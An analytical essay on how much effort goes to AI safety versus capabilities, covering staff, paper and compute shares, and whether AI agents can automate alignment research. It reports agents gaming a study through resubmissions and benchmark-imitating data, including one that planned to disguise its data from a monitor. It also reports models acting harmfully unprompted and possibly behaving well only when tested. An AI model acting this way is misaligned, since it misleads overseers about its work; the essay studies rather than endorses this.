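Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives upper limits, based on public information, for the share of all staff who work on safety teams at five large AI companies. These range from "under 1%" to "under 5%". The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of the field and spent about two hours on each entry.

Arb Research defines AI safety by its aim, as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. The definition includes instruction-following and control but excludes misuse, policy and security. The staff shares cover only safety teams, but the review also lists "iterative alignment", improving a model by optimising its output. Post-training teams do this at most laboratories, and the reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on it full-time "in some sense".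 An engineer on such a team may do the same work as the alignment researchers who built InstructGPT but not be counted as safety staff.

Counting teams works especially badly for Meta, which, according to the review, has "integrated" safety into capabilities research. A company organised this way will seem to have few safety staff however much safety work its researchers do. The reviewers also left out AI agents, which now do some of the research at some companies.

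*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in a 2022 estimate, and 500 on non-technical work, up from 100. The technical workforce therefore grew about 26% a year, close to the 28% in the same writer's earlier model, which is described in the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. Adding Arb Research's post-training staff would nearly double the technical total.

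The growth rate is less certain than it looks. One reader pointed out that the new data put the field at more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the writer had previously estimated fewer than 50, and suggested that each update adds people who had already been working on safety for years. If so, some of the apparent growth between the original figure for 2022 and the new one for 2025 comes from better searching, and the 2025 figure is probably too low as well. In the same forum thread as the 28% model, the writer suspected that the number of people working on AI safety had grown faster in universities than in new organisations linked to effective altruism, so the true total could be much higher than the model's estimate.

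Other entries are probably too high. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed one research centre as having 25 staff, but a commenter who worked there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. Counting people in training would raise the total. Research fellowships in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier, though many may not find jobs in it.

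### Papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers made up 0.5% of those accepted in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025.

The models read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva calls the definitions of these classes the study's main design decision. Safety means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, including protecting against misuse, which Arb Research leaves out. Work on making narrow or already deployed models robust counts as reliability.

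A paper like *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which argues for a method on safety grounds but reports mathematics scores, has to be counted entirely in one category. The safety share therefore depends partly on how researchers describe their work. If mentioning safety in an abstract becomes more attractive, the share can rise without any change in what people study.

Silva mainly objects that the prevailing definition of safety excludes racial harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mention race. The meaning of alignment doesn't obviously imply this exclusion. A hiring assistant that marks down Black applicants against its operator's wishes is misaligned in the ordinary sense, but a paper about it would probably count as ethics.

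*Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and finds a higher share. About 12% of papers at leading machine learning and language conferences in 2025 were about safety, up from 9% in 2022. The largest topic was information hazards, roughly the harm that can come from what a model reveals.

The same data can also show safety research losing ground, because it grew faster than machine learning as a whole but more slowly than generative AI, the fastest-growing part. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose from about 600 to just over 2,000, while the number of papers on generative AI, which includes language models, rose from about 900 to 9,000. The ratio fell from about two safety papers for every three on generative AI to two for every nine. Some safety papers concern other kinds of AI, so the comparison is rough, but the fall is too large for this to explain easily.

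### Compute

The newest compute figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In a sample week, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates to 13–20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Safety's share was about 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

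Anthropic considers these figures conservative. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. If a fifth of the research compute had gone to such work, counting it as safety would have raised safety's share from 6% to 26%. The figures also cover only a single week, so they can't show a trend, and one large training run could change the result. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, which should help with both problems.

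The 6% is a share of research and development compute, not of all Anthropic's compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving customers. If the July week was typical, safety research took roughly 4% of all Anthropic's compute. The filing doesn't give the amount spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic does warn in the filing that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

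OpenAI promised a much larger share in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. The pledge didn't cover compute bought later, so the share would shrink as the company's total grew. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 chips and then doubles its total every year, those 20 chips are 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. Arb Research's review of 2025 lists OpenAI's current safety teams but finds "no named successor" to Superalignment, the team OpenAI set up to do this work.

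In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported another 20% figure, this time for the company's new monitoring. This compute is used to watch AI systems, not for research into aligning them. At 20% overhead, every 100 units of monitored work need another 20 for monitoring, which is a sixth of the total. Counting monitoring as safety therefore makes the safety share much larger, even if nobody does any more safety research.

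Two economics papers by Gan from late 2026 also use a safety share of 5%, but as an assumption, not a measurement. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* takes as a reference case a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same 5% and labels it "assumed" in a table of inputs. Anthropic's 6% doesn't confirm Gan's figure, which is a share of all compute and would be 9% of research compute alone.

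Gan further assumes that a good deal of safety knowledge comes from work outside the safety budget. If $s$ is the share of compute that goes to safety research, the speed of learning compared with the reference case is

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Raising the share from 5% to 20% makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, and cutting it to zero still leaves learning at half speed. Nobody has measured these numbers either, but the general idea is plausible, because people who study or repair models for other reasons also find out how they fail. If so, a laboratory's safety share is a poor guide to how fast it learns about safety.

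### How much the definition can change the number

The share of a laboratory's researchers who work on alignment depends heavily on how alignment is defined. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 30 study catastrophic risks, such as a model that deceives its developers. Another 70 build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and 200 work on post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions and behave well. The alignment share is 3% if only the researchers studying catastrophic risks count, 10% if the safeguards staff are included, and 30% if the post-training staff are included as well.

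The number of capabilities researchers depends just as much on who is counted. Ngo objected to ratios of this kind, pointing out that most machine learning research is applied work. Suppose that 250 of the laboratory's other 700 researchers try to make general models more capable, and 450 adapt them for particular products, such as a tool that reads invoices. The table compares the alignment staff first with everyone else, then only with people who work on general models. In the last column, post-training staff count as capability researchers unless they already count as alignment researchers.

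| Who counts as alignment staff | Number | Ratio to everyone else | Ratio to staff on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 30 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Catastrophic risk and safeguards | 100 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Catastrophic risk, safeguards and post-training | 300 | 0.43 | 1.20 |

The highest ratio is about 40 times the lowest. For the same 1,000 people, a critic could truthfully say that 3% of the researchers work on alignment, and the company could truthfully reply that it has more people on alignment than on capabilities.

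Published papers raise the same difficulty. The 93.6% of papers outside Silva's 6.4% include work on ethics and reliability, along with a general class that covers everything else, from predicting the weather to proving theorems about simple algorithms. It would therefore be wrong to count them all as advancing capabilities.

The choice of definition would matter most if a government set a minimum. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. If a similar rule applied to staff, the invented laboratory would need 334 people. Under the narrow definition, it would have to find another 304. By relabelling its safeguards and post-training staff, it could reduce the shortfall to 34 without anyone changing jobs. Gan notes that regulators can detect and measure compute, but that telling safety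 research from capability research is harder.

### Counting shared work twice

Choosing a definition still leaves open how to count work that serves both purposes. Suppose researchers spend 1 unit of effort on work that helps only alignment, 9 on work that helps only capabilities, and 10 on work that helps both. Several ways of crediting the shared work seem reasonable.

| How the shared 10 units count | Alignment | Capabilities | Ratio | Difference |
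|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 8 |
| In full for both | 11 | 19 | 0.58 | 8 |
| Half for each | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | 8 |
| Only as capabilities | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Only as alignment | 11 | 9 | 1.22 | −2 |

Crediting the shared work to both sides raises the ratio of alignment to capabilities from 0.11 to 0.58, but capabilities is still 8 ahead. More shared work would bring the ratio closer to 1 without changing that difference. So someone who says the overlap has nearly closed the gap and someone who says it has changed nothing may agree about all the facts.

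Anthropic's rule for evenly balanced work corresponds to the fourth row. It suits a company that wants to avoid overstating its safety work, but it hides the overlap between safety and capabilities. If the company moved staff from capabilities-only projects to projects that help both equally, its safety share would stay the same.

These comparisons assume a common unit. Hours and chips can measure the effort in both fields, but not what it achieves, because nobody can say how much honesty is worth a given improvement in programming. Suppose the 10 shared units do as much for capabilities as 10 units of dedicated work, but only as much for alignment as 2. The totals are then 3 for alignment and 19 for capabilities, the ratio is 0.16, and the difference has doubled from 8 to 16. The choice of unit can even change which field is ahead. With totals of 11 and 19, alignment is 8 behind, but measuring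 alignment in units half the size raises its total to 22 and puts it 3 ahead.

### Falling behind in effort

"Alignment is falling behind" can be a claim about effort, rates of improvement, the behaviour of present models, or readiness for future ones. The overlap between alignment and capabilities research affects each claim differently.

If the claim is that safety research is falling behind in effort, a low share isn't enough to support it. A field that always gets 5% is small, but it isn't falling further behind. In Silva's data, the safety share rose about thirteenfold in five years, which looks like catching up. But the conferences also grew, so the gap between the number of other papers and the number of safety papers widened from about 6,900 in 2020 to 17,600 in 2025. The share is the better measure if each new capability paper makes some older safety problems obsolete, while the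 gap matters more if each one creates a new problem to solve.

The overlap weakens the claim that few people work on alignment, since counting post-training staff raised the invented laboratory's share from 3% to 30%. It doesn't weaken the narrower claim that few people study a particular problem, such as models that deceive their developers. At most 30 of the laboratory's 1,000 staff study that problem, however the other 970 describe their work.

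### Falling behind in the rate of improvement

Several measures show capabilities growing rapidly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR found that one of Anthropic's models could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

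Alignment has no comparable series. The 26% yearly growth in technical safety staff is not a fair comparison with these results, because it measures an input and they measure an output. A small group can make a discovery that a large one missed, and a field can double in size while its members work on the wrong problem.

A growth rate also depends on how people express the result. If a model's share of honest answers rises from 90% to 95%, that share has grown by less than 6%. But the share of dishonest answers has halved, which sounds like a doubling of reliability. Anyone comparing alignment's growth rate with that of capabilities can make alignment look slow or fast by choosing which figure to use.

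Shared work doesn't undermine the claim that alignment is improving more slowly than capabilities if it adds the same number of percentage points to both rates. Suppose that without it, alignment would improve by 10% a year and capabilities by 40%. If shared work adds 30 points to each, the rates become 40% and 70%. Alignment then improves much faster than before, but still more slowly than capabilities.

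Work that helps both alignment and capabilities can change the direction of the result only if it helps one more than the other. InstructGPT's training seems to have helped alignment more, at least if "capabilities" means latent ability. A grader that lets developers train a reasoning model for longer could easily help capabilities more.

### Falling behind in how present models behave

Companies' own documents show that current models still misbehave. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic, in the first of 88 risk factors in its prospectus, says its models have already acted in misaligned ways, including taking harmful actions that nobody directed. This shows that there is a problem, but not whether it is getting worse.

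Anthropic's monitoring figures come closer to what a comparison needs, because they include both a rate and a volume. The company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and according to Mint, its monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Publishing these figures regularly could show whether the rate falls as fast as the volume rises. However, the number blocked is not the number of misaligned actions, because a monitor can stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones. The company might also make the monitor stricter from one month to the next.

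The overlap between alignment and capabilities research weakens the claim that alignment is falling behind on faults that customers notice. Product teams work on these faults anyway, so counts of alignment researchers understate the effort. The overlap helps much less with faults that nobody sees. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, in its filing, called a model's possible awareness of being tested a "significant limitation" on judging its safety. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass the safety benchmark and also satisfy the product team.

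### Falling behind in readiness for future models

The last version of the claim compares when developers will build systems that people can no longer supervise with when researchers will know how to align them. The companies usually mean this version when they express the worry themselves. In discussing self-improving AI, OpenAI has written that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to be able to slow or pause development, partly so that alignment research can keep up.

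The overlap between alignment and capabilities research can strengthen the claim that alignment is falling behind. Work that makes today's models more obedient and useful also brings in money and speeds up development. If its methods stop working once people can't judge what the models produce, this work will have made dangerous systems arrive sooner without speeding up a solution to alignment.

Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* illustrates the size of the effect. A laboratory that gives 5% of its compute to safety adds 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, and $S$ units of knowledge multiply the danger at any level of capability by $e^{-S}$. In the reference case, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. By then, safety knowledge has cut the danger to 21% of what it would otherwise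 be. If the same development took 12 months, the danger would fall only to 36%, about 1.7 times as high. The safety share of compute is 5% in both cases, so a count of inputs would not show the difference.

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan fitted the rate of learning to other people's judgements about risk. In the model, if shared work shortened the period from 18 months to 12, it would also have to make safety learning 1.5 times as fast for the laboratory to end with the same knowledge. To get that increase from dedicated research instead, the laboratory would have to raise its safety share from 5% to 20%.

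## Training AI systems to do alignment research

One response to the worry that alignment research won't be ready in time is to have AI systems do it. Companies already use AI agents to help build their next models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether the company's models could help alignment researchers in the same way.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the plan in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He fears a feedback loop in which AI systems help build stronger ones faster, while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. His goal, following Leike, is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could align a superintelligence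 unaided could do it faster by building an alignment MVP first, and could still check its work.

The plan to train AI systems to do alignment research tests whether it can be separated from capabilities research, because both consist largely of reading papers, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. A model that has learned to debug an interpretability experiment can probably debug a training run too. A company can still separate the uses of that skill, for example by assigning a thousand copies of an agent to alignment and none to capabilities. The plan can therefore work even if no skill is unique to alignment research, but it then depends on how companies divide their agents and compute, and capabilities teams can also use any improvement in the agents.

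### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's researchers have tested parts of the plan. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

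In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a disguised harmful request |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
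| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
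| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their findings through a forum and a leaderboard. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's score on tests of college-level knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

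The score on each safety benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. If the method fails to improve any one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gained nothing by working only on the easiest one.

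According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the researchers then implemented. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

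Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could change course. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

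The comparison also depends on which human result is used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the proposals of six human researchers closed 20% on average. These averages suggest that people were hardly competitive. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that one researcher came fairly close without any chance to revise.

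Chen and colleagues later narrowed their title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), dropping the word "reliably". The new title fits the evidence better, since people had already defined all ten failures and built tests for them.

### Which of these skills are specific to alignment

The agents' methods were fairly specific to alignment. They reduced a fault while largely preserving performance on the three capability tests, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended. Chen and colleagues caution that the methods may have damaged abilities the tests did not measure.

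The agents used much more general skills. They searched the literature, wrote training code, built datasets and learned from a score. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a family of methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Someone could replace the honesty benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks and leave most of the system unchanged. The study did not include this test, so it cannot show whether the agents are better at alignment research than at capabilities research.

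People supplied most of what made the work alignment research. They chose the failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, and decided what counted as cheating. In another 60 runs, half the agents started from a human idea and half chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents may need little advice on how to improve a given score, but the experiment didn't test whether they can choose what to measure.

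The agents also cheated in ways that would be familiar to a capabilities team. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark. One agent planned to describe its data as generic so that the monitor wouldn't notice the resemblance to IFEval, one of the study's capability tests. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the researchers say their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

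In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Both figures come from an audit that covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had the advantage of working directly against that kind of audit. The early version had also already received some alignment-related training.

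If this approach works, a model could help align a somewhat stronger successor, as the plan requires. But this kind of training is also one of the last steps in preparing a commercial model, so automating it could make the next release come sooner.

### What the companies' own figures separate

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop, according to Mint. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude worked at this level in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

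The 26% covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't show whether Claude leads about the same share of safety and capabilities work or far more of one than the other. Only the compute figures that Soni and Mint report separate the two kinds of work.

Safety research used 6% of all research compute but 12% of the compute for AI-run research, which implies that it relied more heavily on AI than other research did. If AI-run research used a share $f$ of all research compute, it made up $0.12f/0.06$, or $2f$, of safety compute and $0.88f/0.94$, or about $0.94f$, of the rest, a ratio of about two to one regardless of $f$. If $f$ were 20%, for example, AI would have run 40% of safety research and 19% of other research, measured by compute.

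This is weak evidence against the view that capabilities research is always automated first. A few very large training runs under human direction could have produced the whole difference. Anthropic's rule of counting evenly shared work as capabilities work may also have affected it.

OpenAI's figures on agent work don't separate alignment research from capabilities research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. It sorts the agents' output by phase of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Fixing a bug in a test for deception and fixing a bug in a method for faster training would both count under "build".

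People played a similar role to the one they had in Anthropic's study. They still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI gives alignment as one reason for building an automated researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is probably true, but it assumes that alignment and capabilities research use the same skills. Whether alignment gains as much as capabilities then depends on how OpenAI divides the work between them, which the post doesn't quantify.

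*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track the automation of safety and capabilities research separately. The easiest ways are to test AI systems on tasks from each field and to ask staff how much faster AI makes them, although people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would take much more effort.

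### Advancing the skills that alignment needs most

If companies can't be relied on to favour alignment when they assign work, another option is to favour it when they decide which AI skills to develop. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for developing some skills earlier than others. They think that to do alignment research well, an AI must be broadly aligned, good at AI research and development, and good at messy conceptual questions, which have no answer key and which experiments may not settle. One such question is whether a test for deception would still work on a model that knew how the test worked.

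Greenblatt and Stastny also think it is safer to hand safety research to a less capable model, because such a model could do less damage if it were misaligned. They therefore want AI to be able to automate all safety work before it reaches more dangerous levels of ability. Improving conceptual reasoning could help if poor conceptual reasoning holds back alignment research more than other AI research. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

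Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, makes a related proposal to improve AI systems' strategic judgement. A system with better judgement might recognise that it isn't good enough at alignment to build its successors safely, and help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that the same improvement would help a misaligned system take over.

A reply from 2026 argues that capabilities research also needs the skills Greenblatt and Stastny want to advance. It too suffers when AI systems reason badly about messy questions, judge evidence poorly or become unreliable without an answer key, so progress on any of these problems would probably speed up both kinds of research. Developers also need the AI graders they use in training to judge open-ended work reliably. The reply grants that narrower skills, such as philosophy, may help alignment more than capabilities, but argues that training them would probably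 improve conceptual thinking in general.

Overlap between alignment and capabilities research is not by itself a reason to reject training AI systems to do alignment research, because AI could still speed up alignment research more. Suppose conceptual reasoning takes up 60% of the time in alignment research and 20% in capabilities research, and AI doubles the speed of that reasoning. Alignment research would then take 70% as long as before, making it 1.43 times as fast, while capabilities research would take 90% as long, making it 1.11 times as fast.

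The reply's other, more damaging objection is that the main obstacle to handing over alignment research is trust rather than skill, since current models can still be sycophantic and dishonest. In the example, the AI saves alignment researchers 30% of their original time, but they gain nothing if they must spend all of that time checking its arguments. Capabilities researchers can often test an idea by training a model, so they may keep most of the time they save. The same improvement in conceptual reasoning would then leave alignment further behind. Checking can become the slowest step even in ordinary programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

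The reply concludes that working directly on trustworthiness is more promising, and that the missing skills will probably arrive anyway as models improve. It doesn't claim to know that advancing those skills would be harmful. Its conclusion seems right for conceptual work that people can't check. Greenblatt and Stastny's approach has a stronger case where people find it hard to think of a good argument but easy to recognise one.

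### Whether training in one skill spreads to others

The dispute also depends on whether developers can improve one kind of reasoning without improving the rest. Some experiments suggest that they can't. Models trained on logic puzzles became better at unrelated mathematics tests. Prompting models to think step by step helped with many kinds of problem and encouraged researchers to develop new training methods. Bai and colleagues found that training their larger models with feedback on ordinary conversation slightly improved the models' programming.

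Other results show that improvement on one test doesn't always carry over to others, even closely related ones. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised for a single safety benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. It carried over to a new benchmark only when the agents used several benchmarks for the same failure. Safety behaviour in a small model may generalise differently from reasoning skill in a large one, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that all training generalises widely.

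None of these experiments tests the disputed case, because logic and mathematics have answer keys and the skills in question are for problems without them. A better experiment would train one copy of a model to criticise philosophical arguments and another, for the same length of time, on ordinary text, then test both on tasks from alignment and capabilities research. If the first copy scored 20 points higher than the second on alignment tasks but only 3 points higher on capabilities tasks, Greenblatt and Stastny's approach would look promising. If it scored 20 points higher on both, the reply's claim about overlap would be correct. The result would still depend on reliable grades for the alignment tasks, which are especially hard to get for conceptual work.

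### Whether capabilities research will be automated first

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. They evaluate "number-go-up" research by checking whether a clear measurement improved, normal science by asking whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, and conceptual research mostly by thinking about it. Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work. Alignment research includes a lot of normal science but also has important conceptual parts, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields such as philosophy.

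AI agents learn and work best when they can see whether they have succeeded. Success is easier to measure in capabilities research than in alignment research, which suggests that capabilities research will be automated sooner. Chan and colleagues consider this possible, and add that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety has improved.

One forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher rating meaning that AI could speed the area up more easily. The ratings combined the forecaster's judgement with that of three AI models. The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

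Feedback and compute were the most heavily weighted factors, and they almost cancel out. Capabilities research scored 7.5 for the quality of its feedback, compared with 3.4 for safety research. But safety research scored 8.1 for being limited by labour rather than compute, compared with 4.5 for capabilities research. AI labour helps less when a project is limited by compute. Improvements to pretraining, which depend on very large training runs, were rated harder to speed up than AI control or interpretability. The ratings are guesses, but they show that ease of scoring doesn't alone determine which research is easiest to speed up.

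Another counterargument is that capabilities experiments may come to take longer than safety experiments. Once AI agents can do most tasks that take a week, researchers may have to run them for a week to see whether a new version is better. Safety researchers can often rely on shorter tests, because they would not wait to see whether a model takes over. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to require long tests, since these failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Their own agents could test hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. For harder failures, they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

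Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also slow the automation of capabilities research and other sciences, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. He also thinks automated researchers could begin with experimental alignment work and use it to find better ways to check conceptual work. But the solutions may arrive after capabilities research has accelerated, when little time is left. Mistakes may also matter less in other fields than in alignment.

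Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and two colleagues explain why such mistakes could be dangerous in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging anything, they may produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. A team that wrongly believes it has succeeded will go ahead with the next model, which it could have delayed had it known it had no solution. The August study reduced this risk by using benchmarks chosen in advance, which meant avoiding the conceptual work where the risk is greatest. A capabilities team that makes a similar mistake is more likely to notice, because the new model will usually do worse on tests.

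## Arguments about whether work that advances both is a net gain

Researchers who build better graders, or train AI systems to do alignment research, mostly accept that their work will also speed up capabilities. They do the work anyway because they expect the benefit to outweigh the harm. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without this work, so they and their critics reason from simplified models of AI development, and a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

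### Units of progress and years of time

The simplest defence of work that advances both alignment and capabilities is that it can advance alignment more. If a project produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress, people will know more about aligning dangerous systems by the time they arrive than they otherwise would have, even though the systems arrive sooner. This argument assumes that enough alignment progress of one kind can make up for having less time to work on another.

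Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this assumption and thinks most work defended in this way does more harm than good. In his toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step depends on the one before, so extra staff can't finish a chain sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years, the alignment research won't be finished in time, because the chains still take 25 years and only 24 are left.

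The result depends on the length of the chains. In 26 years, 36 people could do the parallel work by each finishing five of the five-year pieces, while four others each worked through a chain. If the last 100 person-years instead consist of 20 chains of five years each, the project becomes very valuable.

| The serial work | Researchers needed without the project (26 years) | Researchers needed with the project (24 years) |
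|---|---|---|
| 4 chains of 25 years | 40 | No number is enough |
| 20 chains of 5 years | 40 | 5 |

Soares also picked a date that makes two years decisive. If AGI were 40 years away, researchers would finish the chains with or without the project, and if it were 15 years away, they would fail either way. Nobody knows the date, so the project lowers the chance of finishing them in time. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance of having at least 25 years is 62.5%, and bringing every date forward by two years lowers it to 57.5%. The project is then worthwhile only if the field would otherwise have less than a 92% chance of finishing the parallel work in time.

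Under Soares's own assumptions, the field would probably finish the work. He suggests that, realistically, a tenth of researchers would do the job correctly, and only half the time. The 600 or so technical safety researchers of 2025 would then do 30 useful person-years of work a year, and if the field kept growing by 26% a year, it would complete the 900 in about ten years. Labour would not be the bottleneck, so the project would give up time for something the field would get anyway. The conclusion reverses with five-year chains and AGI only eight years away. The field would have done about 620 of the 1,000 person-years by then, so the project would make the difference between failure and success.

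Soares bases his belief in long chains on his reading of the history of science. General relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a new generation has to learn flawed concepts before anyone finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many talented people join once the danger is obvious. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people, so he is least willing to accept that kind of work when it also advances capabilities.

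He is more willing to accept one from theoretical work like agent foundations, which he thinks shortens the chains. He also expects mainstream researchers to be slower to pick up its results. But he grants that if an unusual idea does speed up AI, it may do so by more than a mainstream idea that someone else would have had a few months later.

People who expect AI to help with alignment research can dispute the 25 years. In the plan Marks supports, each generation of models helps researchers make the next one safe, so nobody would need to complete a deep theory first. In *What just happened?*, Ngo replies that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could appear to work until it failed. The history of science doesn't settle this, because it has many examples of slow conceptual work but none in which AI could do much of the thinking.

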